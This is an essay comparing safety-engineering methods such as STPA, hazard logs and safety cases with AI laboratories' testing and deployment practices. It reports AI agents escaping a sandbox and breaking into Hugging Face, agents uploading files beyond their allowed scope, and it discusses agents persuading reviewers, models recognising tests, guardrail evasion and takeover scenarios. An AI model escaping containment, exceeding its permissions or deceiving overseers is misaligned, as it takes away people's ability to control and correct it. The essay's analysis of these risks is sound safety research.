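Machine learning researchers can fairly point out that aircraft engineers haven't measured their failure rates before release either. The committee that wrote an earlier edition of DO-178C looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors, found none it could trust, and set no numerical target for such errors. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the committee's position as saying that the probability of failure must be very low, but nobody can prove that it is, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later acknowledged that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

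IEC 61508 has a similar tension. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Engineers therefore infer that a system is reliable from how they built it and what they knew beforehand. They keep the design simple, change as little as possible from a design that has worked for years, and use methods with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next project will fail. The formula applies only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of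 no convincing way to measure resemblance between programs.

When they returned to the subject in 2011, they complained, much as John McDermid did, that little hard evidence supports the recommended practices. They were also annoyed that people had used their argument to defend certification without measurement. Strigini went further in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), telling a workshop that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".

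One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, separate safety equipment had to provide it. Testers can realistically check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, because about 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support it. An AI developer could similarly put guards around a model, provided that the guards don't fail on the same inputs as the model.

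The researchers are therefore right about measurement, and engineers who claim to have demonstrated a rate of one failure in a billion hours should be embarrassed, but I don't think this helps the laboratories much. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that confidence in conventional software rests largely on a strong understanding of how it works, which engineers can seldom get for learned behaviour. A laboratory knows some things before testing, such as how earlier models behaved in use, but new models can do things that the earlier ones couldn't. If nearly all confidence in a very reliable system has to come from what people knew before they tested it, a laboratory starts with much less confidence than an aircraft manufacturer does.

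## The safety engineers' criticisms and the researchers' replies

Before engineers test a safety-critical system, they decide which harms to look for and how much risk to accept. Critics from safety engineering say that AI laboratories have done this work badly or have made decisions that belonged to somebody else. Researchers have answers to most of these criticisms, though some of the answers concede much of what the critics say.

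### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse the laboratories of "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer by training. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can show that a system is safe enough until somebody has decided how much risk is tolerable.
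2. In a democracy, the public and its representatives make that decision, and technical experts only supply the estimates.
3. No public body has made the decision for AI, so the laboratories have set their own limits, although they have an interest in lenient ones.
4. The laboratories have given new meanings to terms such as "safety" and "red-teaming", which other people still read in the engineers' sense.

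They conclude that an AI system can look as though it meets established safety standards when nobody has checked it against them.

The idea that experts should only supply estimates comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target of one death a year for every 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target would allow three or four. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor will kill, but they can't use those estimates alone to determine which of these numbers a country should accept. Starr thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when experts made that choice themselves.

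Engineers use "safety" to mean protecting people, property and the environment from a system, even one that works exactly as its makers intended. Khlaaf and West say that laboratories use the word to mean keeping a model to its makers' intentions, or stopping dangerous abilities from spreading. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. Red-teaming a model is closer to what engineers call stress testing. Khlaaf and West also object to how the laboratories use the term "safety case".

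They worry most about military buyers, who may assume the familiar words have their usual meaning. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no general test for vehicles. But according to Khlaaf and West, Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate large models for military use, assessed general capabilities and did not build on established military safety practice. A model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence of how well it will identify military targets.

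Researchers who study catastrophic risks reply that the engineers' approach is too narrow. An engineer who looks for component failures could approve a model that works perfectly but helps a beginner make a biological weapon, or one that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear technology and cybercrime, and that a capability is not a hazard in the engineers' sense. They consider the idea of models with their own goals speculative.

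The researchers are right about the harm, but the old definitions don't exclude it. The ISO/IEC guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and directs standards writers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A model that can talk a beginner through making a poison fits that definition. Engineers mainly lacked practice with this kind of hazard, because the computers they assessed, such as elevator controllers, couldn't teach people how to do harm.

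In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which might end the dispute over the word "safety". They therefore reject both the view that the field is only about future catastrophes and the view that it is a branch of safety engineering. Their definition also covers work on biased decisions, privacy and misinformation. They argue that the choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries affect which researchers politicians consult as experts.

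A better definition would not settle who sets the limit on acceptable risk. Even if everyone agrees that biological weapons are a matter of AI safety, it doesn't follow that a company should decide what chance of a biological weapon is acceptable. California's 2025 act defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, but sets no probability that developers must stay below. The question of who sets the limit is the most serious part of Khlaaf and West's case, and the reply about misuse doesn't address it.

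The safety engineers are less convincing when they refuse to accept average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. But anyone can compare Waymo's injuries per mile with those of human drivers, whatever caused the injuries. The objection is stronger in war, where nobody has comparable figures for targets chosen by people and by automated systems.

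### Why a reliable model may be unsafe

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks the laboratories are examining the wrong object. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Dobbe relies on Nancy Leveson, who worked with John Knight on the 1986 experiment on independently written programs and became a pioneer of system safety, the study of how whole systems cause or prevent accidents.

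Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the machine, the people who use it, their instructions and their surroundings. She distinguishes it from reliability, which is a part's ability to do its own job without failing. When laboratories train a model on human feedback or filter its answers, they change one part of that system. Dobbe concludes that such work may make a model more reliable but cannot show that anything is safe.

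A reliable part can still do harm, for example if a government uses accurate face recognition to persecute a minority. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of programs that predict crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police patrol one twice as heavily and so record twice as many offences there. A program trained on those records will correctly predict where the police will record the next offences. If the police then send even more patrols to that district, the next version of the program will learn from even more lopsided records.

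In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. The accident could happen without any part breaking. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

An unreliable part can also be harmless. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

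The same reasoning applies to alignment, which means getting a model to do what its makers or users intend. If hospital staff tell an aligned model to order drugs but forget to mention a patient's allergies, the model may follow the instruction exactly and still harm the patient.

Dobbe considers "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because engineers can only define safe behaviour once they know what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. He also raises what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility: software has no physical limit like the strength of steel, so it can grow until nobody understands it. Developers under commercial pressure then tend to patch it instead of redesigning it.

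A laboratory can reply that it has no single setting to analyse, because its customers may put the same model in a call centre, a law firm or a ship. It also can't study products that don't exist yet. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a real difficulty. Dobbe would say that it proves his point that people should often use simpler models for safety-critical work.

His own example of weather forecasts suggests a less drastic conclusion. If pilots can fly safely with unreliable forecasts, a ship or a hospital could in principle be safe with an unreliable general model inside it, though "safe" may be the wrong word for the model alone. But somebody has to analyze each system, and they need to know how the model tends to go wrong.

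### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explores whether laboratories and safety engineers could share this work. John McDermid is the York professor who complained in 2001 that the software standards lacked evidence. He and his colleagues call the engineers' work downstream safety, because it examines a product in the setting where people will use it. Upstream safety is the laboratories' work of examining a model apart from any particular use, such as testing whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

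The most important safeguard can depend on where a robot is used. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry's safety standard has a procedure for this, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Covering all the arrangements is harder than analysing one real car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

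McDermid and colleagues therefore suggest that laboratories describe the general ways models depart from what people want. Downstream engineers would then work out what each departure could cause in their product. For example, models often perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. Engineers who want to use a French self-driving car in Germany would ask whether the road signs look different, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether the car can read them from as far away.

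Suppose a shipping company adapts a general model to plan voyages, and the laboratory that built the model reports that it sometimes drops an item from a long list of instructions. The company's engineers realise that the model could leave out an order to avoid a sandbank, so they add a simple program that checks every plan against a depth chart and rejects any route that is too shallow. The laboratory couldn't have identified this danger itself because it had no way to know about the sandbank, and the company might not have known about the omissions without the laboratory's report.

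McDermid and colleagues describe their proposal as speculative. In a chemical plant, engineers know the intended flow through a pipe and can ask what happens if there is too much or none. For a general model, the intended behavior is often unclear, so it is hard to say what counts as a departure from it. Engineers also do most of this analysis by hand, which is too slow for the number of AI products and how quickly they change.

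The gap between the two groups' numbers is hard to interpret without knowing what the model is used for. Laboratories report attacks that get past a model's safeguards tens of percent of the time, while engineers may allow no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For a model that plans a ship's voyages, the high rate hardly matters if a successful attack only makes the model swear at the crew, but it is intolerable if the attack sends the ship into a harbour wall.

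The arrangement works best when a company builds a specific product and the laboratory tells it enough about the model. When somebody asks a chatbot about chest pain, there is no such company between that person and the laboratory, and McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on direct uses like this. Those regulators would also have to watch for shared failures. If airlines, railways and ferry companies all built their booking systems on one model, the systems could fail in the same way at the same time, and no company would discover that danger by analysing only its own system. Upstream safety is therefore partly a source of information for engineers and partly a separate job that has to be done well.

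### Four questions for AI developers

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote about the safety frameworks that AI companies at a summit in Seoul had promised to publish. They organised their criticism around four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how the danger should affect the way people build it, and how much anyone should trust it.

Developers who don't define the system tend to draw its boundary too tightly, around the model alone. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own, because the hazards depend on what the software does to a particular aircraft. The boundary should also include how an AI service is delivered. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and a laboratory that changes a widely used model overnight could also break many systems that rely on it at once.

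Nuclear engineers decide how good a reactor has to be by choosing the worst events it must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and they have to justify the choice. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the Seoul commitments concentrated on extreme harms without explaining how those harms were selected. They want the same analysis for everyday harms, such as people losing their jobs to systems that are just good enough, or mediocre information making the public distrust institutions. A company can follow its framework perfectly and still fail the public if the framework leaves out the risks that society is mainly worried about.

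Developers should also use different methods when the danger is greater. A developer whose system fails once in a thousand uses cannot reduce that to once in a billion by trying harder with the same techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separate guard that checks the outputs, or several layers of protection that fail in different ways. They found no mention of either in the company and government frameworks they examined, which relied on red-teaming and on adjusting the model itself, an approach they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

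To decide how far to trust a system, a developer has to judge both how safe it is and how confident it is in that judgement. Somebody who is 95 percent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but is alarming for a reactor. The developer must also justify using its measurements to answer the questions people care about. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 test requests for help with poisons. A buyer wants to know whether the released model will help a poisoner, so somebody has to explain why real poisoners won't be more persistent than the testers. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI assurance lacks theories for this step. They also want reviewers to attach written doubts to specific steps in the argument, and developers to answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

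Researchers can reply that a laboratory may replace a model before its engineers have finished the argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) had already conceded in *Assurance 2.0* that people see traditional assurance as holding back innovation, and that it is often slow and expensive. They propose a more rigorous approach that allows only five kinds of step in a safety argument and requires each conclusion to follow logically from the claims that support it. They expect engineers to find the work easier when they know exactly what each step requires, and to update the argument as the system changes. This may well speed up the writing, but strict logic also exposes missing evidence, and engineers may not know how to supply that evidence for a neural network.

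Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the maker of a general model can't work through every use. They suggest analysing some representative uses in detail, from the hazards to the safety requirements. This seems a fair request, since a laboratory could start without any new theory.

### The case for learning from use

Researchers also have positive reasons for working as they do. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues gave one in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They expected software safety methods to carry over no better to machine learning than methods for electrical and mechanical equipment had carried over to software. Training leaves a neural network's behaviour in "inscrutable weights". Engineers have no specification to check these weights against, and they can't easily trace an error to its cause or remove every error with short corrections.

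Hendrycks and colleagues argued in their paper that safety needs attention early. They cited an estimate that people make about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They also gave the example of the internet, whose designers didn't plan for security, an omission that decades of patches haven't made up for. They suggested that organisations as careful as those that run nuclear plants might operate future models. Safety engineers can therefore cite the paper in support of their position almost as easily as the laboratories can.

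Most of the engineers accept that nobody can check learned weights in the usual way, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want guards. OpenAI has used the same idea. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman described how a model helped design the company's own computer chip. With a month left, the team let the model make more improvements instead of studying those it had already made. The team could do this because it had set up the design so that it could verify the result, but there is no comparable check for a conversation.

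The laboratories rely on iterative deployment for hazards that nobody can check for in advance. Besides the statistical argument for it, they can point out that people use products in ways their makers don't foresee. OpenAI paid about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its release in 2022, and Brockman says its popularity still surprised him. If each release is only a little more capable than the last, the surprises should be small enough to correct before the next one.

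Brockman adds that holding a model back has disadvantages too. When developers restrict models that can find security flaws, he says, those defending computer systems lose time they could have spent on repairs. He says OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability all as requirements and advances step by step.

Engineers also correct products already in service, as Airbus did with the A320. McDermid and colleagues want developers to reduce uncertainty before deployment and then watch for failures they did not prevent. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much a developer must show before release and whether it could deal with problems afterwards.

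Leveson's work offers a way to judge when releasing a model in steps makes sense. As Dobbe explains in his 2022 chapter, whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and an adequate understanding of it. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it and observe some of its use, but understands it poorly. If it instead lets people download the model, it can't withdraw their copies or see what they do with them. Releasing in steps then makes much less sense, because the laboratory can't take back a step that turns out badly.

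Iterative deployment also does not address harm before release. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stratechery's interviewer objected that OpenAI had not used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. Brockman replied that the AI had done very creative things to get out, and that OpenAI now worked to much higher standards. Safety engineers regard a sandbox as a guard, which someone independent should try to break before anyone relies on it.

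Yann LeCun defends learning from use by comparing AI to jet engines. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that decades of refinement, rather than any general principle, had made jet engines safe enough for airliners to cross half the world on two of them. He expects AI to become safe in the same way.

Jet engines did improve with experience, but their engineers could find out why one had failed. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an American accident report on a broken fan blade. Investigators traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started near where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. The blade had completed 32,636 cycles, roughly one per flight. Fifteen other cracked blades had been found in engines of the same type, after an average of about 33,000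 cycles, so an airline could work out which of its blades to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that causes are hard to locate in a neural network. A developer who can't find the cause of a bad answer can't list the other prompts that would trigger the same fault.

Engineers also plan for engines to fail. McDermid and colleagues describe how a disintegrating engine can cut an aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines, a danger serious enough that designers consider it separately. The FAA certifies engines before they carry passengers. LeCun's analogy supports refinement, but the engines were refined under outside approval and in aircraft that could survive losing an engine.

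Some defenders of the laboratories argue instead that one careful company may not make the world any safer. Suppose its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's model has a 3 percent chance. If the careful company delays its release for a year and all its customers move to the rival, the delay may increase the total risk.

Competition can have this effect. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. But few people would accept competition as an excuse for what Boeing did. The argument better supports a rule that binds every company than one company's decision to ignore good practice. It is also a poor reason to skip cheap precautions, such as an independent test of a sandbox, which would hardly make a laboratory lose its lead. Khlaaf and West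 reject the national version of the argument, that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, because they think unreliable models would weaken the armed forces that adopted them.

### When there is no second attempt

Aviation engineers learned from crashes because enough people survived to investigate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that AI developers won't have that chance. They argue that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours, and that developers can't know those goals in advance because they grow these systems instead of designing them. Trial and error cannot make the technology safe if the first serious failure leaves nobody to correct it.

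The accompanying page compares the laboratories with NASA, which requires a crewed launch to have at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. That is about 27 to 68 times NASA's limit, and unlike astronauts, the people at risk have not volunteered. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because NASA's applies to one launch and Amodei's is a personal guess about a whole technology, but an engineer who thought a rocket was that dangerous would not get permission to launch it.

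MIRI's best precedent is from the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability of this was higher than three in a million. The physicists couldn't find out by trial and error, but they understood the physical laws well enough to calculate the answer. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a neural network, so MIRI thinks no developer could proceed safely at present, however careful its engineering.

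Critics can object that weaker systems will fail first and developers will be able to learn from those failures. The page says that the laboratories are ignoring a growing number of warning signs, so there are evidently small failures to study. MIRI would answer that these lessons may not carry over, because a model that is too weak to escape provides little evidence about one that could, and models can often recognise tests. Much depends on how suddenly AI becomes more capable. If it improves gradually, the first dangerous failure should resemble earlier ones and developers have a reasonable chance of being ready for it, but after a large jump they might face a new kind of failure.

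Khlaaf and West regard existential risk as speculative and think it distracts from the failures of systems already in use. Bloomfield and Rushby take extreme risks more seriously, but say that planning should cover recovery both before and after a situation escalates, even when the possible loss is catastrophic. An AI trying to seize power would presumably need time, money and computers, and each of these would give people a chance to notice and stop it. MIRI would doubt that people could outwit such a system for long. Neither side can settle this with accident statistics, because no such accident has happened.

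If MIRI is right, better safety engineering at the laboratories would not be enough, because the argument applies to even the most careful developer. The engineering response would be to avoid needing such a system, as some industries do when they redesign a plant so that it doesn't rely on SIL 4 equipment. For AI, this would mean continuing to use models whose failures people can survive and refusing to build the others. Someone would have to tell them apart before training begins.

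## Trials of hazard analysis and safety cases on AI systems

Some researchers have tried to find out whether safety engineering methods work on AI by applying them to AI systems. Most did this on paper, using invented companies or published sketches rather than a laboratory's own systems. By late 2026, OpenAI had also begun to use safety cases while training its models.

### Four steps, on an agent that sends email

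System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Nancy Leveson's view that accidents come from poor control of a whole system. Engineers use it in aviation, carmaking, railways and defence. With many older methods, engineers divide a system into components and ask what happens if each one fails. With STPA, they ask how the people and machines controlling a process could give it a wrong instruction, or fail to give a right one, even when every component works.

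Suppose a food wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its email. The agent reads customers' messages, writes replies and sends them. An employee must approve any reply with an attachment, and an administrator can suspend the agent's access.

The analyst first lists the losses that the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss would be a customer's confidential prices reaching a competitor. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, which is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition. Here the hazard is that the agent sends one customer's information to another, so the safety constraint is that the agent must not do this.

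Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what each can observe. The manager writes the agent's instructions, the agent tells the mail server to send messages, the employee approves attachments, and the administrator can suspend everything. The analyst can already see from the drawing that if the administrator sees the log of sent messages only on Fridays, a leak that starts on Monday could continue all week.

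In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks whether it could be unsafe in four ways. For the employee's approval, the answers might be:

| What goes wrong with the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A customer waits two days for a price list |
| It is given when it shouldn't be | The employee approves a reply to Harris Foods with Harrison Foods' prices attached |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The employee approves the text, and the agent attaches the file afterwards |
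| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval covers a whole conversation, and the customer later copies in a competitor |

A missing approval annoys the customer but discloses no information, so the analyst can exclude it when analyzing this loss. The other three are unsafe control actions. The analyst doesn't yet ask how likely they are or whether anything already prevents them.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The employee might approve the wrong price list because the approval screen shows only the file's name, the two customers' names look alike, and the employee has 200 messages to approve that day. Analysts use these explanations, called loss scenarios, to find remedies. For example, the screen could open the attachment, a simple program could compare the customer number in the file with the recipient's, and an approval could lapse when the recipients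 change.

Neither the mail server nor the approval screen malfunctioned. A benchmark that scored the agent's replies would probably have missed the problem, since the reply may be excellent. But the results depend on what the analyst includes in the drawing. If the analyst leaves out the agent's ability to create forwarding rules, nobody will ask the four questions about that command.

### What Mylius found on a frontier agent

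AI companies' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but they don't describe a systematic method, according to Mylius (2025). In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a frontier system to see whether it would help. Rismani and colleagues had already applied STPA in case studies of AI systems with narrower purposes.

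Mylius analyzed an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Other researchers had already published a safety case sketch for this scenario. He listed six losses and started from 18 hazards, then focused on one of each. To show how the method works, he traced four unsafe control actions to loss scenarios, without claiming that they were the most important.

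In one of his scenarios, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to accept suspicious work. In a third, an ordinary software bug causes a reset to fail, and nobody checks whether it worked.

The management scenario shows the value of STPA most clearly. A laboratory could test the model and its monitoring thoroughly without discovering that the head of research can overrule the person who wants to stop it. STPA reveals this because the analyst has to draw people and departments in the same diagram as the software.

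However, the exercise doesn't show that a laboratory had missed anything, because Mylius compared his results with a published sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive and didn't see any company's internal analysis. He also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors. All six losses in his analysis fall on the company, such as lost code, fines and reputational damage. An analyst working for the public would have started from a different list, so the method doesn't determine whose losses count.

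The exercise also didn't change a working system. Mylius recommends that a laboratory try the method on one threat, with one or two people. Somebody who already works in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. The team would compare the hazards it found with those the laboratory had already identified, and record the cost. That would be a much better test than a desk exercise, especially if the people judging the hazards didn't know which method had produced each one.

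Some evidence on the cost of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, comes from a trial at Google that did not involve frontier models. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a Google service. They identified defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the work had come earlier. The trial took less than ten engineer-months, which a large laboratory could easily afford. However, the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook with Nancy Leveson.

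Machine learning researchers may find the process slow and its results subjective, since STPA gives no probabilities. Mylius replies that analysts can concentrate on the hazards they worry about most, and that expert judgement may be the best guide available when data is scarce. He also expects laboratories to reuse much of each analysis. For example, if the wholesaler gives its agent access to the calendar, the analyst can add the new commands to the existing drawing and ask the four questions about each.

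Replacing the model is harder to handle. The new version may have the same place in the diagram and the same commands but be far more persuasive. The analyst would then have to reconsider every scenario that assumed a human reviewer could resist it. STPA can record these assumptions, but somebody still has to test whether they hold for the new model.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The losses, hazards and scenarios from an STPA can provide the structure for a safety case. A company might claim that its email agent is safe because it prevents each listed loss, and support this by showing that it has dealt with each hazard and scenario. Mylius recommends this structure partly because it makes updates easier. When an incident disproves an assumption, the company can see which claims depended on it.

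Safety cases have a longer history than STPA. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, and they later spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. Two 2024 papers brought them to frontier AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Marie Buhl and colleagues considered a wider range of hazards, including help with making weapons, and acknowledged that there was "still little clarity" about what a safety case for a frontier model would look like.

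Both papers cited the use of safety cases in other dangerous industries as a reason to try them on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Researchers then published templates and sketches, such as an argument that a model isn't capable of serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI papers they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

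Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan work at the University of York, where Habli and John McDermid developed the idea of upstream and downstream safety. They think AI researchers borrowed the name and general idea of safety cases but left out much of the practice. If so, the success of safety cases in the nuclear industry is not a reason to expect the AI versions to succeed.

They object mainly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Clymer and colleagues said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, but chose to focus on deployment. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing a system, and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests.

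The timing matters because a developer that considers weapons risks early can remove dangerous material from the training data. If it waits until the model is finished, it has to rely on refusals and filters or train the model again. A safety case that covers only deployment also leaves out accidents during training and testing, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

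They also object that some AI safety cases present evidence without explaining why it is enough to support the claim. One template does this for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Suppose a model fails all 50 hacking exercises. To support the claim with that score, the writer must argue that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the testers gave the model the tools an attacker would have, and that the model performed as well as it could. A reviewer who accepts the score might still reject one of these steps, but may not notice that a step is needed if the writer leaves it out.

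Feakins and colleagues are more positive about hazard logs, in which engineers keep a running record of each hazard and what they are doing about it. They think AI developers are "well-placed" to keep such logs because the companies already publish test results and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. But a system card usually describes one model at one time, whereas a hazard stays open in a log until somebody deals with it or formally accepts the remaining risk, even if the company has released more models in the meantime.

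In October 2025, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file in its answer. In April 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to use only local files put some on the internet to share them with other agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes both incidents and the company's disclosure framework of 16 September 2026. Staff now report such behaviour to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. An entry in a hazard log after the first upload would have made somebody responsible for preventing another, and the second upload would have shown that the remedy had failed. OpenAI may have kept an internal record like this, but a public list of incidents only tells outsiders what has already happened, while a hazard log should also include dangers that haven't caused an incident yet.

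### A branch of the weapons example

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case to show what they want instead. It deals partly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and splits the argument into development, deployment and the period after deployment. The branch below follows their structure and the safeguards they discuss, but some of the evidence was added here for illustration.

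- **Main claim:** The model does not lead to a catastrophe.
  - **Supporting claim:** The developer has controlled the risk that the model will help somebody make such a weapon.
    - **During development:** The developer has removed dangerous material from the training data where it can, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Evidence:* tests of what the model knows and what it refuses.
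    - **At deployment:** Guardrails block dangerous answers, and the developer limits who can use the riskiest abilities. *Evidence:* attempts by experts to get past the guardrails.
    - **After deployment:** The developer looks for misuse and corrects weaknesses. *Evidence:* records of the problems it has found and how quickly it has fixed them.

Developers add safeguards in sequence because each one is incomplete. The training data is too large for anyone to remove every dangerous passage, so the developer also trains the model on human feedback. That training is imperfect, so the developer may teach the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" must either accept it or pay for more work. The risk owner may also have to accept side effects of the safeguards, such as a model that flatters its users because people rated flattering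 answers highly.

The argument has to explain how the safeguards work together. Somebody who disguises a dangerous request as a chemistry lesson may get past both the model's refusals and a separate filter, so the developer can't assume that the two fail independently, just as engineers can't assume this of separately written programs. The developer could have excellent evidence about each safeguard and still be far too confident about the pair. A safety case that stated the assumption of independence would at least let a reviewer object to it.

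The developer must also decide when to stop adding safeguards. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the risk owner stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. They suggest that this also helps with extinction, where even a tiny probability seems to produce an infinite risk, but it isn't clear how. If the possible harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to reducing it, and the developer can never stop. Someone would first have to give extinction a finite weight or set a probability of it that society will tolerate, and the principle provides neither.

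The example is a weaker trial than Mylius's because the developer is imaginary and the evidence for its branches comes from published research by different groups. It shows that the format can hold an argument about a frontier model, which few people doubted, but not that writing the argument would change a developer's mind about releasing one.

### Does the format harm reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt objected on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly. Feakins and colleagues report that he would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. In the title of his post, he asks companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases.

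The format could have this effect because the writer is given the conclusion in advance. Suppose an employee has to write a case that a model is safe to release next month, and nine tests look reassuring but one is ambiguous. She will probably look for a reason to discount the ambiguous one. If her manager had instead asked how dangerous the model was, she might have mentioned that result first.

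The York critics reply that their own field has worried about this for years. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave criticised "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wants to believe. Timothy Kelly, a leading writer on safety arguments, complained in 2008 about safety cases that were left on a shelf unused. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case avoids these problems by collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and they see Greenblatt's complaint as support for their criticism of safety cases for AI.

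This reply is a large concession, because if experienced engineers can produce paper safety under a regulator's supervision, a laboratory racing to release a model certainly can too. But it also shows that the problem isn't unique to AI and that engineers know some of its causes. For example, a safety case written in the last month before release is much more likely to justify decisions already made than one begun before training, when the company could still change the design easily.

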